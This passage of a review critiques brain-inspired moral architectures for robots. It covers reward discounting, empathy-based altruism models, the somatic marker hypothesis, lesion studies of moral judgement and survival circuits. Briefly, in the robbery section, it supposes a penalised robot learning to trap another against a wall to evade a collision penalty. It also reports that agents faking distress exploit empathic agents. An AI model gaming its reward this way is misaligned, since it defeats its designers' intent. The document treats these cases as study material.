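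In human brain scans, the striatum responds to immediate rewards as well as long-term ones. In 2004 Samuel McClure and colleagues found that the ventral striatum was more active when people could choose to receive money immediately, which is almost the reverse of VirtuosA's division. Joseph Kable and Paul Glimcher offered a simpler explanation in 2007. In their study, activity in the ventral striatum followed how much each person valued an option at every delay, so immediate money may simply have been worth more to McClure's volunteers. Saori Tanaka and colleagues found in 2004 that there is a gradient within the striatum, with lower areas tracking rewards expected soon and upper areas tracking those expected later.

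The amygdala fits its role less well. Catharine Winstanley and colleagues found in 2004 that rats with damage to part of the amygdala became more impulsive. If the amygdala represented the appeal of immediate reward, the damage should have made them more patient. István Hernádi and colleagues reported in 2015 that monkeys saving up for a larger reward had amygdala neurons whose activity reflected how long they would go on saving.

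Using two estimates with different discount factors is still reasonable engineering, and recordings of neurons by Masset's team suggest that brains keep many such estimates. But brains don't seem to keep the long-term ones in the striatum and the short-term ones in the amygdala.

### The price of a robbery

The size of the penalty R1 needs depends on how far ahead it looks. In this illustrative example, a delivery earns 1, γ is 0.9, honest delivery takes 10 steps and robbing R2 takes 4. Every step counts as a delay, including the first. Counting the first step scales all the values equally, so it doesn't affect the comparison.

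| Plan | Calculation | Value at the outset |
|---|---|---|
| Honest delivery | 0.9¹⁰ | 0.35 |
| Robbery without a penalty | 0.9⁴ | 0.66 |
| Robbery with a penalty of 0.3 at step 2 | 0.9⁴ − 0.9² × 0.3 | 0.41 |
| Robbery with a penalty of 0.5 at step 2 | 0.9⁴ − 0.9² × 0.5 | 0.25 |

A penalty p reverses R1's preference when 0.81p is greater than 0.656 − 0.349, so p must exceed about 0.38. R1 would keep robbing R2 with a penalty of 0.37 and become honest with a penalty of 0.39, although nothing about theft or R2 would have changed.

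The necessary penalty also depends on circumstances that have no moral importance. If a supervisor notices only a quarter of robberies, the penalty has to exceed about 1.5. If stolen supplies bring double the reward and the supervisor notices every robbery, it has to exceed about 1.2. The penalty applies only to what the sensors detect. If the programmer penalises collisions, R1 may learn to trap R2 against a wall without touching it.

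It is unclear whether VirtuosA's emotion centre, which predicts the next immediate reward, would help. If "next immediate reward" means the reward on the next step, both plans start with a tag of 0, because nothing good or bad happens until later. If it means the first reward or penalty to come, however far off, any penalty at all gives robbery a negative tag. The programmer would have to choose between these readings.

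A reward centre that worked as intended and predicted all these numbers perfectly would still recommend robbery if the penalty were absent or only 0.3. Copying the striatum more accurately would make R1 better at pursuing the rewards on the designer's list without improving the choice of rewards.

### Learning to avoid shocks for a stranger

People also learn from what happens to others, and their brains seem to use some of the same mechanisms for this as for their own rewards. Lockwood and colleagues scanned volunteers' brains during the experiment that found people rely more on model-free learning when protecting a stranger. The analysis covered 9,792 choices by 36 people.

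Each trial had two stages. A volunteer first chose between two pictures. Each picture usually led to one coloured zone but led to the other about 30% of the time. In that zone the volunteer chose between two more pictures, and that choice led to a painful electric shock or no shock. The chance of a shock from each picture drifted, so the volunteers had to keep learning. In some blocks the shocks were for the volunteer and in others for another participant. The experimenters delivered a tenth of the shocks at the end.

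Activity in the ventral striatum tracked prediction errors, rising when a shock unexpectedly did not come and falling when one unexpectedly did. It tracked these errors whether the shock was for the volunteer or the stranger, with no significant difference between the two. This is some of the evidence a designer needs to apply findings about juice and food rewards to behaviour towards others, though a scan cannot show that the striatum was necessary for the learning.

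Other regions did distinguish between self and stranger. Signals in the thalamus and caudate followed the errors in opposite directions for the two. Part of the anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobe, was more active when volunteers repeated a choice that had just spared the stranger, but not when they repeated one that had just spared themselves.

The more strongly volunteers rejected harming one person to help several others, the more model-free they tended to be when protecting the stranger. The correlation was 0.37, but with 36 people the true value could be anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.62. Lockwood and colleagues do not rule out that people simply made less effort for a stranger. They think this unlikely, because volunteers switched more often only after hurting the stranger, not after sparing them.

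Humans already care to some extent about a stranger's pain before they take part in an experiment like this. R1 has no such concern for R2 unless a programmer or mentor provides it, even if its reward centre uses the same learning rule.

### Trading profit against pain

A second group of experiments measured how much money people would give up to prevent pain. In 2014 Molly Crockett and colleagues recruited 160 people and paired them anonymously. One person in each pair chose repeatedly between a smaller sum with fewer shocks and a larger sum with more shocks. The chooser always kept the money, but the shocks went sometimes to the chooser and sometimes to the other person. On average, people gave up about twice as much money to spare the stranger as to spare themselves.

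*Neurocomputational mechanisms of moral decision-making*, an abstract for a University of Oxford talk, reports that across several experiments most people would rather harm themselves than a stranger for profit, and that this preference went with weaker responses to profit in the striatum. In the scanning study, published in 2017, the people who most wanted to avoid hurting others had the weakest responses to money they earned by hurting them.

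This suggests that a programmer could also discourage R1 from stealing by reducing the value of stolen supplies instead of subtracting a penalty. In the example above, R1 would prefer honest delivery once a stolen load was worth less than about 53% of an honest one. R1 would then have no reason to avoid detection, as long as the program could reliably identify stolen loads.

Crockett's team also gave drugs to 175 volunteers in 2015. Those who took citalopram, which increases serotonin activity, gave up more money than a placebo group to prevent pain to themselves or a stranger. Levodopa, which the body converts into dopamine, removed the extra concern for the stranger. Designers should therefore be careful about treating dopamine as a simple measure of moral motivation, though raising dopamine for hours with a drug is very different from a brief burst that signals an error.

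### A robot with a pleasure hormone

Most robots that learn from reward have nothing resembling enjoyment. Lewis and Cañamero (2016), in *Hedonic quality or reward*, gave a small humanoid robot called Nao a simulated pleasure hormone and tested whether the hormone helped it survive. The robot needed "food" and "drink", which were red and green balls placed around a walled arena two metres across. Its deficits in energy and water grew steadily, and if either reached 100, the robot "died". Starting from deficits of 20, it could last 3 minutes and 20 seconds without eating or drinking.

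The robot's motivation to satisfy each need followed the rule

motivation = deficit + deficit × α × cue

Here the cue is the apparent size of the nearest suitable ball, and α (not a learning rate) sets how much that cue matters. At low α the robot mostly follows its needs, and raising α makes it more easily drawn to whatever is in view.

The researchers fixed α in three conditions and let the hormone control it in a fourth. The robot released hormone when its situation improved, for example when it started to eat, and the extra hormone halved about every 3.3 seconds. The sight of a ball therefore mattered more just after a successful bite, which made the robot more likely to keep eating. Each condition had ten runs of up to six minutes. In the easy arena the robot could see plenty of both resources, but in the difficult one a box blocked its view and the food and drink were in separate areas.

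| Setting of α | Mean discomfort, easy arena | Mean discomfort, difficult arena | Deaths in ten runs, difficult arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.1 | 49.8 | 65.7 | 9 |
| Fixed at 0.35 | 33.3 | 52.8 | 2 |
| Fixed at 0.6 | 27.1 | 50.6 | 4 |
| Controlled by pleasure | 39.7 | 61.9 | 5 |

Discomfort is a combined measure of the two deficits. The robot survived every run in the easy arena. Pleasure did better than the lowest fixed setting but not as well as the other two. Lewis and Cañamero note that they had not tuned the hormone for performance, and they see its main benefit as flexibility. With a fixed α, a robot that persists in eating is also distracted more by things it does not urgently need, while the hormone increased persistence without much increasing distraction.

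A third experiment added pleasure unrelated to need, as if one resource simply tasted good. When drink was scarce, the robot died in four of ten runs without the extra pleasure, one of ten when drinking was more pleasant, and three of ten when eating was. Average discomfort fell with either kind of extra pleasure. With ten runs per condition, the difference between four deaths and one could easily be chance, but it is plausible that extra pleasure from a scarce resource helps, because it encourages the robot to take plenty when it finds some.

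The robot did not learn in any of these experiments, so its pleasure was neither a training reward nor a learned expectation. It also had only its own needs to satisfy. A designer could add a burst of pleasure after a kind act, but that pleasure would heighten the robot's response to any ball in view, which might make it more likely to eat than to help again.

### Agents that share another's distress

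Yi Zeng's group at the Chinese Academy of Sciences makes the suffering of others part of an agent's own reward. *Brain-Inspired Affective Empathy Computational Model and Its Application on Altruistic Rescue Task* (Feng, Zeng and Lu, 2022) starts with a simulated agent that has an artificial "pain" state. The agent predicts where each move will take it. Hitting a dangerous object disrupts its controls, so that it moves left when it selects a move to the right. The mismatch between its predicted and actual positions triggers the pain state, and the agent turns red.

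In Feng and colleagues' model, an agent sees itself turn red while its pain neurons are still active. A learning rule strengthens connections between neurons that fire close together in time, so the sight of red becomes linked to pain. When the agent later sees another agent turn red, its own pain neurons fire. The design is based on mirror neurons, which respond both when an animal acts and when it sees another do the same. The model also includes neurons that respond only to the agent's own actions, so that it can tell whose pain it is. In the test, a second agent was trapped in a danger zone. The first agent, which had no task of its own to give up, learned to press a switch that freed the second.

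A later model adds that conflict. Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Building Altruistic and Moral AI Agent with Brain-inspired Emotional Empathy Mechanisms*, which the group had revised by November 2025, connect the emotion neurons to simulated dopamine neurons. Another agent's distress lowers the dopamine neurons' firing rate, S, and relief raises it again. The model computes an error and uses it to correct a prediction, P:

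δ = S − P

P ← P + 0.2δ

The agent's total reward is the reward from its own task plus 30δ. Unlike temporal-difference learning, this rule has no γ and no term for the next state, so P follows the recent firing rate and does not forecast future reward. Taken literally, the equations also imply that the agent gets used to distress. If S fell from 1 to 0 and stayed there, 30δ would start at −30 but shrink to about −3 after ten steps, as P caught up.

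In the rescue task, the agent lost 1 reward point for each step and gained 10 for reaching its own goal. The researchers varied its empathy by inhibiting some of the emotion neurons. With these neurons firing at 95% of their full rate, the agent rescued its companion in every episode once training had stabilized. At 70% it did so in five to nine of every ten episodes, and at 20% or below it never did. Agents with moderate empathy helped less often when the companion was further away.

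Whether the agent helps depends heavily on the sizes of the rewards. It began to help when empathy supplied more than 47.3% of the combined reward, or about 9 points against the 10 for its own goal. The multiplier of 30 lets a fully empathic agent pass this threshold easily. The designers chose this multiplier, as they did the penalty for robbery, and Zhao and colleagues say they amplified the reward for altruism so that it would take priority. They also report that more empathic agents had stronger altruistic preferences, as more empathic people do. But they define altruistic preference as empathy's share of the reward, so the definition almost guarantees this agreement.

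A second test involved three agents and ten snowdrifts. Whenever an agent cleared one, all three received 6 points, but the agent that did the work lost 4. Agents with the two highest levels of empathy cleared about 8.5 drifts on average. Agents using four other methods cleared fewer, from 4.3 for a standard reinforcement learner to 6.7 for agents that shared their rewards.

Some of the improvement may come from having a stronger learning signal of any kind, which weakens the comparison. Clearing a drift earns an agent a net 2 points, so even a selfish agent should clear one if nobody else will. Yet the new agents without empathy cleared only about 0.3 drifts, far fewer than the standard learner, which also had no empathy. They seem to learn their own interests poorly.

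Agents that respond to distress are also easy to exploit. When a companion faked distress half the time, a highly empathic agent made 124 useful rescues and 63 useless ones over ten trials, and reached its own goal only four times. Zhao and colleagues then had the agent check whether the companion's surroundings were dangerous, which eliminated the useless rescues. They acknowledge that the deception was crude and that subtler deception would be harder to counter. The group's *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* centres its design on this kind of reasoning about others.

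The researchers also tried the model on two Nao robots. One learned to associate the forced bending of its arm with pain, and called out "Stop it!" when a person bent the other robot's arm. The researchers fed the other robot's joint signals directly into the first robot's network, so it did not recognise the injury by sight.

*Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024) trained simple agents that had to keep their own internal needs in balance and could share food. Agents that could only perceive a partner's need did not reliably share, but agents did share when the partner's need disturbed their own internal state. Agents with both abilities shared more selectively. These agents had direct access to each other's internal states, which a robot working among people would have to infer from faces, voices and behaviour.

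## Emotional tagging: the amygdala

Unlike the empathic agents, VirtuosA has a separate emotion centre, which Crook and Corneli map to the amygdala. Researchers can test that mapping fairly directly, because a few people have lost part or all of the amygdala on both sides of the brain. Some of these people are less willing than others to do harm, and some can still panic, which makes it hard to treat the amygdala as the brain's emotion centre.

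### Tags, feelings, moods and predictions

An emotional tag is a positive or negative value attached to an idea, object or action before it is chosen. A negative tag on the idea of ramming R2 could steer R1 away from it without R1 feeling anything.

A felt emotion is a conscious experience, such as the dread a driver feels when the brakes fail. A mood lasts longer and need not be about anything in particular. *The Brain Is Adaptive Not Triune* explains that psychologists often describe a feeling by its valence (how pleasant it is) and arousal (how much energy it has). VirtuosA's tags have valence but no arousal.

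Unlike a reward estimate, which is wrong if a different amount of reward arrives, an emotional tag need not predict anything. For example, many people refuse a glass of juice after watching someone dip a sterilised cockroach in it, even though they accept that the juice is safe. VirtuosA lacks this distinction because its emotion centre learns to tag an idea by predicting the idea's immediate reward. As a result, R1's negative tag on ramming R2 would fade if the site's managers stopped penalising collisions.

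### The somatic marker hypothesis

The neurologist Antonio Damasio proposed the best-known theory of emotional tags in the early 1990s. He wanted to explain why people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex made ruinous decisions about work, money and friends, even though they reasoned well and scored normally on intelligence tests. One patient spent almost half an hour listing reasons for and against two possible appointment dates, then immediately accepted the one Damasio suggested.

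Damasio proposed that these patients had lost their "somatic" (bodily) markers. When an action turns out badly, the body reacts with a racing heart, sweat or a tight stomach, and the brain links that reaction to that kind of action. When the person later considers something similar, the ventromedial area partly recreates the bodily state, or simulates it in the areas that sense the body. The resulting unease counts against the option before the person has worked through its consequences. In this theory, the amygdala mainly triggers reactions to things that are present, such as a snake, while the ventromedial area triggers reactions to thoughts and memories.

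In a critical review, Dunn, Dalgleish and Lawrence note that much of the evidence comes from a single card game, the Iowa Gambling Task. Players choose cards from four decks, two of which pay more on every card but also carry much larger losses.

| | Each losing deck | Each winning deck |
|---|---|---|
| Gain on every card | $100 | $50 |
| Total losses over ten cards | $1,250 | $250 |
| Net result over ten cards | −$250 | +$250 |

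In 1997 Antoine Bechara, Damasio and colleagues gave the game to ten healthy people and six patients with ventromedial damage. They measured sweating with skin electrodes and paused the game at intervals to ask what the players thought was going on. Before the healthy players could say which decks were bad, they began to sweat more when about to choose from one, and started to avoid those decks. The patients never developed this warning response and kept choosing the losing decks, even the three who eventually worked out which decks were bad.

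In *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, Maia and McClelland (2004) challenged the claim that healthy players chose well without knowing which decks were better. Bechara's team had asked broad questions, which a player with partial understanding might answer vaguely. Maia and McClelland asked more detailed questions and found that healthy players who chose well could usually say which decks were better. They reported the better strategy more reliably than they followed it. If so, conscious knowledge could explain their choices, and the game provides no evidence of an unconscious marker.

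In *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*, Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005) replied that Maia and McClelland had tested no patients and had not measured skin conductance. They also argued that markers can be conscious or unconscious, because the theory concerns what turns knowledge into action. The three patients who understood the game but played badly support this argument. But in making it, the researchers gave up the most striking claim of the 1997 experiment, that bodily responses came before conscious knowledge.

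Another possible explanation for the patients' behaviour is that they may have trouble abandoning a choice that used to pay. In the original game, neither losing deck has a loss in its first two cards, so players learn to like those decks and then have to change their minds. When Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah rearranged the cards in 2005 so that the losses came early, patients with ventromedial damage played about as well as healthy people.

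The game also requires less foresight than it seems to. Each loss comes on the same card as a gain, so a learner with a discount factor γ of 0 could succeed by averaging the results of enough cards. It would value the losing decks at −$25 a card and the winning decks at +$25. VirtuosA's emotion centre, which predicts only immediate reward, could do this. But it would not warn of consequences that arrive much later, as Damasio meant his markers to do for people.

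### Plebe's model of stolen fruit

Plebe's 2014 model uses emotional tags to learn one moral rule, against taking fruit that belongs to someone else. It follows neo-sentimentalism, the view, derived from David Hume, that moral judgements depend on dispositions to feel certain emotions.

The model's input is a simple scene containing either an apple or a plus sign. It also receives a taste signal of four numbers in two rows, and the ratio between the rows indicates how pleasant the taste is. An apple in the bottom right quarter of the scene belongs to somebody else, and a schematic sad and angry face appears after it.

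Each brain area is a small grid of artificial neurons, or units. The orbitofrontal cortex has 256, the ventromedial area 144, and the amygdala and the ventral striatum 64 each. The activity x of a unit depends on signals from other areas and from its neighbours:

x = f(g₁ a·v + g₂ e·n − g₃ h·n)

Here v is the activity arriving from other areas and n is the activity of nearby units on the previous step. The unit's connection strengths are a for signals from other areas, e for neighbours that excite it and h for neighbours that inhibit it. The constants g₁, g₂ and g₃ set how much each source matters, and f keeps the result within limits. The program typically repeats this calculation about ten times before reading the activity.

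The connections learn by a Hebbian rule, which strengthens a connection when the units at both ends are active together:

a ← (a + ηxv) / ‖a + ηxv‖

The learning rate is η, and dividing by the total strength stops the connections from growing without limit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a unit has two incoming connections, each of strength 0.5, and η is 0.25. If the unit is fully active and only the first input is active, the strengths first become 0.75 and 0.5. Dividing by their total of 1.25 gives 0.6 and 0.4, so the first connection strengthens and the second weakens.

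Training has two main stages. In the first, which does not involve the amygdala, the model sees apples and plus signs in every position and tastes them, and the orbitofrontal cortex and ventral striatum learn that apples are good. In the second, the angry face appears after each apple in the forbidden corner. The amygdala receives the face through the thalamus and the sight of the apple through the orbitofrontal cortex, so its connections learn to link that apple with anger. In Plebe's list of settings, the amygdala's input to the ventromedial area appears to have a weight of −0.5, compared with 2.0 for the orbitofrontal input, so the amygdala's signal counts against taking the fruit.

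To find the model's decision, Plebe identifies which ventromedial units respond most distinctively to free fruit, to forbidden fruit and to a plus sign. The program adds up the activity of each group, giving more weight to the most distinctive units. A fixed rule then makes the model grasp the object if the free-fruit group has the highest total, and ignore it otherwise.

By the end of the first stage, the model grasped the apple about 90% of the time and the plus sign less than 5% of the time. By the end of the second, it grasped free apples more than 90% of the time and forbidden apples less than 1% of the time. Plebe claims that the model had learned a moral rule, in the form of a strong inhibition against certain actions.

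The results show that a network arranged like this can learn to treat the same object differently in different places, using signals of taste and anger. But Plebe wrote the step from "this is forbidden fruit" to "leave it alone" into the fixed rule. The network only had to produce a distinctive pattern of activity for apples in that corner. In principle, a smiling face might also have worked if it made the activity distinctive enough.

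The model also has no way to learn why taking the fruit is wrong. As Plebe describes the training, the angry face appears after an apple appears in the corner, whether or not the model takes it. The model would learn much the same thing from an electric fence around that corner. It could not be expected to take the apple when its owner offers it, or to leave an apple alone when its owner has put it somewhere else. Because an angry face always counts against the fruit, the model would also learn not to take fruit from a shared tree if a bully scowled at everyone near it.

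Plebe expects the work to make only a small contribution to moral science and presents it as a first attempt. In the 2015 journal version, he calls the model the Moral Neural Engine (MONE), a name that appears once in the earlier paper. The model still covers only the theft of food, and he describes the emotion involved as guilt, learned from the victim's angry face. Guilt usually includes a belief that one has done wrong, but the model represents it only as a negative signal from 64 units.

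### Moral judgement after ventromedial damage

Plebe's design implies that damage to the model's amygdala should make it steal more, because it would lose the signal that separates forbidden fruit from free fruit. The model could not decide anything without its ventromedial area, because the program reads every decision from there.

People with ventromedial damage can still make moral judgements, but some of those judgements change. In *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007) tested six patients with ventromedial damage on both sides of the brain, twelve people with damage elsewhere in the brain and twelve healthy people. They presented each person with 50 imaginary situations. Eighteen raised no moral question. Eleven were "impersonal" moral dilemmas, such as diverting a runaway boxcar towards one person to save five.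 The other 21 were "personal" and more upsetting, such as pushing somebody off a bridge to stop the boxcar.

The patients answered like everyone else in the non-moral and impersonal cases. In the personal cases, their odds of accepting the harmful act were about 2.8 times those of the healthy group and 3.3 times those of the group with other brain damage. The difference came from 13 dilemmas on which healthy participants also disagreed with one another, such as whether to smother one's own baby to save a group of people. For these, the patients' odds of accepting were 4.7 times those of healthy people, so if a healthy person had a 40% chance of saying yes, a patient would have a chance of about 76%.

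All six patients still rejected harmful acts that saved nobody, such as abandoning a baby to avoid the trouble of caring for it. Koenigs and colleagues suggest that the patients knew the ordinary rules against harming people and in favour of saving lives, but lacked the emotional reaction that makes most people hesitate when those rules conflict. The patients' skin barely responded to disturbing pictures, and their families reported a loss of empathy, guilt and embarrassment, severe in five of the six. Their mood was normal, though, so a person can lose emotional reactions to particular things without becoming depressed.

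This looks like good evidence for emotional tags, but reduced emotion does not explain everything about these patients. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other can accept, or refuse and leave both with nothing. Patients with ventromedial damage refuse unfair offers more often than other people do, apparently out of anger. Koenigs and colleagues argue that the damage weakens concern for others but leaves anger at provocation poorly controlled. *The role of social cognition in decision making* adds that the game involves real money, while a dilemma about a boxcar is hypothetical.

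The patients may also have trouble with anything not immediately present. According to *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage*, they tend to judge acts by their results and neglect intentions, so they misjudge accidents and failed attempts to do harm. The ventromedial area could be combining values, as in Plebe's model, or regulating emotions that arise elsewhere. Hu and Jiang (2014) favour the second role in *An emotion regulation role of ventromedial prefrontal cortex in moral judgment*, but describe the area's precise function as still underspecified.

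### The opposite result after amygdala damage

In *Breakdown of utilitarian moral judgement after basolateral amygdala damage* (2022), van Honk, Terburg and colleagues gave the same set of dilemmas to five South Africans with Urbach-Wiethe disease and found them less willing to sacrifice one person for many. They should have been more willing if the amygdala supplied the aversion that ventromedial patients lack. The disease, a rare genetic condition, had left calcium deposits on both sides of the brain in the basolateral amygdala, the part that most resembles cortex, but the central and medial nuclei were intact.

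The researchers compared these five people with eleven healthy people from the same region, matched for age, intelligence and religion.

| Type of situation | Difference in "yes" answers, patients minus healthy group |
|---|---|
| Not moral | +3 percentage points |
| Moral, with no life sacrificed | −8 points |
| Moral, with a life sacrificed | −61 points |

Only the last difference was clear. All eleven healthy people would flip a switch to divert a trolley from five people to one, but none of the five patients would. In another dilemma, testing a vaccine would kill one person but save millions. Ten of the eleven healthy people accepted the test, and no patient did. But more than half of each group would encourage a vaccine that would make a small number of unidentified people ill.

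The patients said they understood what would happen to the five people on the track. Four explained that they could not sacrifice the one person because it was too distressing or painful. The fifth could not give a reason but said her choice felt best.

To explain this, van Honk and colleagues draw on experiments with rats, in which the basolateral amygdala supports goal-directed choices and the central and medial part supports habitual ones. They propose that the human basolateral amygdala evaluates outcomes in a model-based way and restrains a model-free system that responds to the act itself. On this account, patients with basolateral damage are still repelled by the act of killing, but no longer give enough weight to the lives it would save.

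This is hard to reconcile with an emotion module that supplies only a quick feeling about each idea, as VirtuosA's does. Switching off such a module should make harmful acts less repellent, but damage to the basolateral amygdala seems to have left the repulsion in place and weakened the ability to weigh an act's results against it. On van Honk's account, a more accurate artificial amygdala would need at least two parts, one that reacts to an act and one that evaluates its results. VirtuosA gives the second job mainly to its reward centre.

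Plebe's model has the same problem, since its amygdala only opposes actions. The patients' answers do not refute the model outright, because the patients judged harmful acts like everyone else when nobody's life was at stake, and stealing fruit puts nobody's life at stake.

### What five patients can show

The difference between the two groups is unlikely to be a fluke. All five patients accepted fewer sacrifices than any of the eleven healthy participants, and the chance of that would be 1 in 4,368 if brain damage made no difference.

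Five patients are too few to estimate how large the effect is in general. Even if 45% of people with this damage would flip the switch, all five people in a sample this size would refuse about one time in twenty. The patients also all had the same rare disease from birth, so their brains may have adapted in ways that an adult's would not after a stroke.

The explanation is less certain than the result, because the experiment did not separately measure model-based learning, and someone could also refuse to kill on firm principle. Results from five people with one disease cannot establish Terburg's conclusion, in the Utrecht University news release *People with damage to small area of the brain lack willingness to sacrifice others*, that the basolateral amygdala is essential for deciding to sacrifice a life for the greater good.

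Damage to the hippocampus, which supports memory and imagining scenes, can have a similar effect. *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making* (McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2016) found that patients with this damage also rejected sacrifices more often than healthy people, and their skin responses showed increased emotional arousal. However, van Honk and colleagues cite a patient with damage to both the hippocampus and the amygdala who accepted more sacrifices than usual. The network clearly matters, but these cases do not establish a single function for each part.

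Later work complicates the idea that people with basolateral amygdala damage are too kind to kill. In earlier experiments, van Honk's group had found that people with this damage invested twice as much as healthy people in strangers who might not repay them. But *Steeper social discounting after human basolateral amygdala damage* (Kalenscher, Lüpken and colleagues, 2025) reports that their generosity fell faster than healthy people's as the recipient became socially more distant, from a close friend to a stranger. Differences in empathy, personality or number of friends did not explain this. The researchers now connect the area with adjusting generosity to the relationship, which is a very different function from tagging ideas as good or bad.

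### Panic without an amygdala

Many people associate the amygdala mainly with fear. A patient known as S.M., who lost the amygdala on both sides, showed no fear when researchers took her to a haunted house or let her handle snakes. An artificial amygdala might therefore seem the obvious place for a robot's fear.

In 2013 Justin Feinstein, John Wemmie and colleagues tested S.M. and two other people with damage to both amygdalae. Each took a breath of air containing 35% carbon dioxide, which makes the body react as if it were suffocating. The University of Iowa's *New study contends different areas of brain responsible for external versus internal threats* (2013) reports that they gasped, their hearts raced and they tried to tear off their masks. Afterwards they described the experience as panic and said it was new to them. The researchers had expected no panic, because Wemmie's earlier work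 in mice had shown that the amygdala detects carbon dioxide and produces fear.

Three people without an amygdala could still feel fear, so the amygdala is not necessary for all fear. The researchers who studied them concluded that it matters for fear of external threats, but that other parts of the brain can produce panic when the threat comes from inside the body. A robot with the same division would need one system to recognise an approaching forklift and another to detect that its own battery was overheating.

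### Survival circuits instead of an emotion centre

Joseph LeDoux, a neuroscientist whose research did much to link the amygdala with fear, now considers it a mistake to have called the amygdala part of a "fear system", according to *Understanding Emotions*. In LeDoux (2022), *As soon as there was life, there was danger*, he argues that people inherited defensive survival circuits from earlier animals. These circuits detect a threat and start a response, such as freezing or a faster heartbeat. The conscious feeling of fear comes from cognitive circuits in the cortex.

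LeDoux's distinction explains how someone can jump back from a snake before feeling afraid. It also fits the carbon dioxide experiment, since in his account conscious panic does not need an amygdala. But the experiment fits rival views too, including one in which circuits deep in the brain produce simple feelings directly.

*The Affective Core of the Self* argues that LeDoux makes emotions depend too much on higher thought, because decades of research by Jaak Panksepp found similar emotional circuits in all mammals. *The Four Realms of Existence. A New Theory of Being Human*, a review of LeDoux's book of the same name, contrasts him with Damasio, who holds that feelings such as hunger and pain helped early animals regulate their bodies. If feelings have that function, a survival circuit without them is incomplete.

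A robot designer can use LeDoux's distinction without settling this dispute. A program can detect and respond to threats without feeling anything, and calling it a survival circuit avoids suggesting that it does feel. His view also suggests building several circuits for different needs instead of a single emotion centre that gives every idea a score.

### Survival circuits in simulated fish

Budaev, Giske and Eliassen (2018) built AHA (Adapted Heuristics and Architecture), a cognitive architecture for studying how animal behaviour evolves. It is based on LeDoux's survival circuits, and an agent might have circuits for hunger, fear and reproduction. Each circuit combines what the agent senses, inside and outside its body, into one number for motivation, and the agent's genes determine how strongly it responds to each signal. Age and hormones can then adjust this number, for example by suppressing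 the urge to reproduce in young agents.

The circuits compete, and the winner sets the state of the whole organism. The winner's motivation becomes the agent's *arousal*. To take over, another circuit must exceed the current arousal by a margin that shrinks as arousal rises. This stops the agent from dithering between minor needs but lets it react quickly when a predator interrupts an urgent search for food. If no circuit takes over, arousal gradually falls, so the agent does not stay in one state forever.

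The current state also changes what the agent perceives by weakening unrelated signals. A frightened fish, for example, barely notices food. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a very hungry fish has an arousal of 0.8 and that fear must be 5% higher, at 0.84, to take over. A nearby predator would normally produce fear of 0.9, enough to make the fish flee. But if hunger halves the signals of danger and fear falls with them to 0.45, the fish goes on feeding and may be eaten. If its arousal later drops to 0.2, fear might need to be 30% higher to take over, so a fear of 0.26 would be enough to make it flee.

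Budaev and colleagues tested the architecture on a simulated population of 10,000 fish that fed on plankton and avoided predators. Before acting, each fish ran the expected result of each option through its own survival circuits and chose the option that would leave it with the least negative arousal. The fish did not learn during their lives, but those that survived and grew could pass on their genes, with random mutations. After about 50 generations, the population was eating more than 80% of the available food, and predators were catching fewer fish. These results come from a single run of 100 generations, which the researchers offer only as an illustration.

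One difference from LeDoux is that Budaev and colleagues call the states of their circuits emotions and describe the fish's ability to assess its own state as elementary self-awareness. LeDoux would call the fish's response to a predator defensive behaviour and would not infer that the fish felt fear.

VirtuosA's tags each apply to one idea, whereas a survival state in an AHA-style emotion system would change what the robot notices and which actions it considers. If R1 had one circuit for deliveries and another for helping, an urgent delivery could weaken its perception of R2's breakdown so much that the idea of helping never arose.

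Something similar can happen to people. In 1973 John Darley and Daniel Batson sent theology students across a campus to give a talk, past a man slumped and groaning in a doorway. Of those in no hurry, 63% offered help, compared with 10% of those who believed they were late. Darley and Batson suspected that some of the hurried students had seen the man without realizing that he needed help.

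## Executive control: the prefrontal cortex

A hurried theology student who stopped for the groaning man would have had to keep in mind that helping mattered more than being on time, and interrupt a walk already under way. Psychologists call this executive control: holding a goal in mind and using it to direct attention and override stronger responses. Crook and Corneli assign this function to VirtuosA's executive centre, which they map to the lateral prefrontal cortex. There is good evidence that this area helps people stick to a goal, but much less evidence that it helps them choose a good one.

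### Four jobs under one name

Executive control covers several abilities that a robot could have separately. Suppose R1 is making a delivery when it finds R2 broken down beside a load of supplies. To behave well, R1 has to hold the goal of repairing R2 while it deals with its own load, inhibit its practised response of taking R2's supplies, and plan the repair. Something also has to make the repair worth more to R1 than a quick delivery, which is a matter of choosing values.

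These abilities are partly separate in people too. In 2000 Akira Miyake and colleagues tested 137 students on updating working memory, switching between tasks and suppressing automatic responses. The three abilities correlated moderately, between 0.42 and 0.63.

Choosing values depends heavily on areas outside the lateral prefrontal cortex. O'Reilly, Russin and Herd, in *Computational models of motivated frontal function*, divide the work of a motivated decision among three areas:

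| Area | What it represents | VirtuosA's module for this area |
|---|---|---|
| Lateral prefrontal cortex | Possible plans of action | Executive centre |
| Orbitofrontal cortex | The outcomes of a plan and how good they are | Social attachment |
| Anterior cingulate cortex | The overall worth of a plan, including its costs | None |

They cite recordings from monkeys that fit this division. Orbitofrontal neurons tracked the value of options the monkey had looked at earlier, which would help the monkey compare outcomes. Neurons in the other two areas tracked the value of only the option the monkey was attending to.

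### How a goal wins a competition

Earl Miller and Jonathan Cohen published the most influential account of the prefrontal cortex in 2001. They proposed that the area maintains a pattern of activity that represents a goal, and that this activity biases competition elsewhere in the brain in favour of whatever serves the goal.

Their main example is the Stroop task, in which people see a colour word such as "green" printed in red ink and have to name the ink colour. The goal of naming the ink strengthens the colour pathway without suppressing the stronger habit of reading. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reading supports the answer "green" with a strength of 0.8 and colour vision supports "red" with 0.5. If the goal adds 0.4 to the colour pathway, the person answers "red", because 0.9 is greater than 0.8. If the person's concentration slips and the goal adds only 0.2, the colour pathway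 reaches only 0.7 and the person answers "green".

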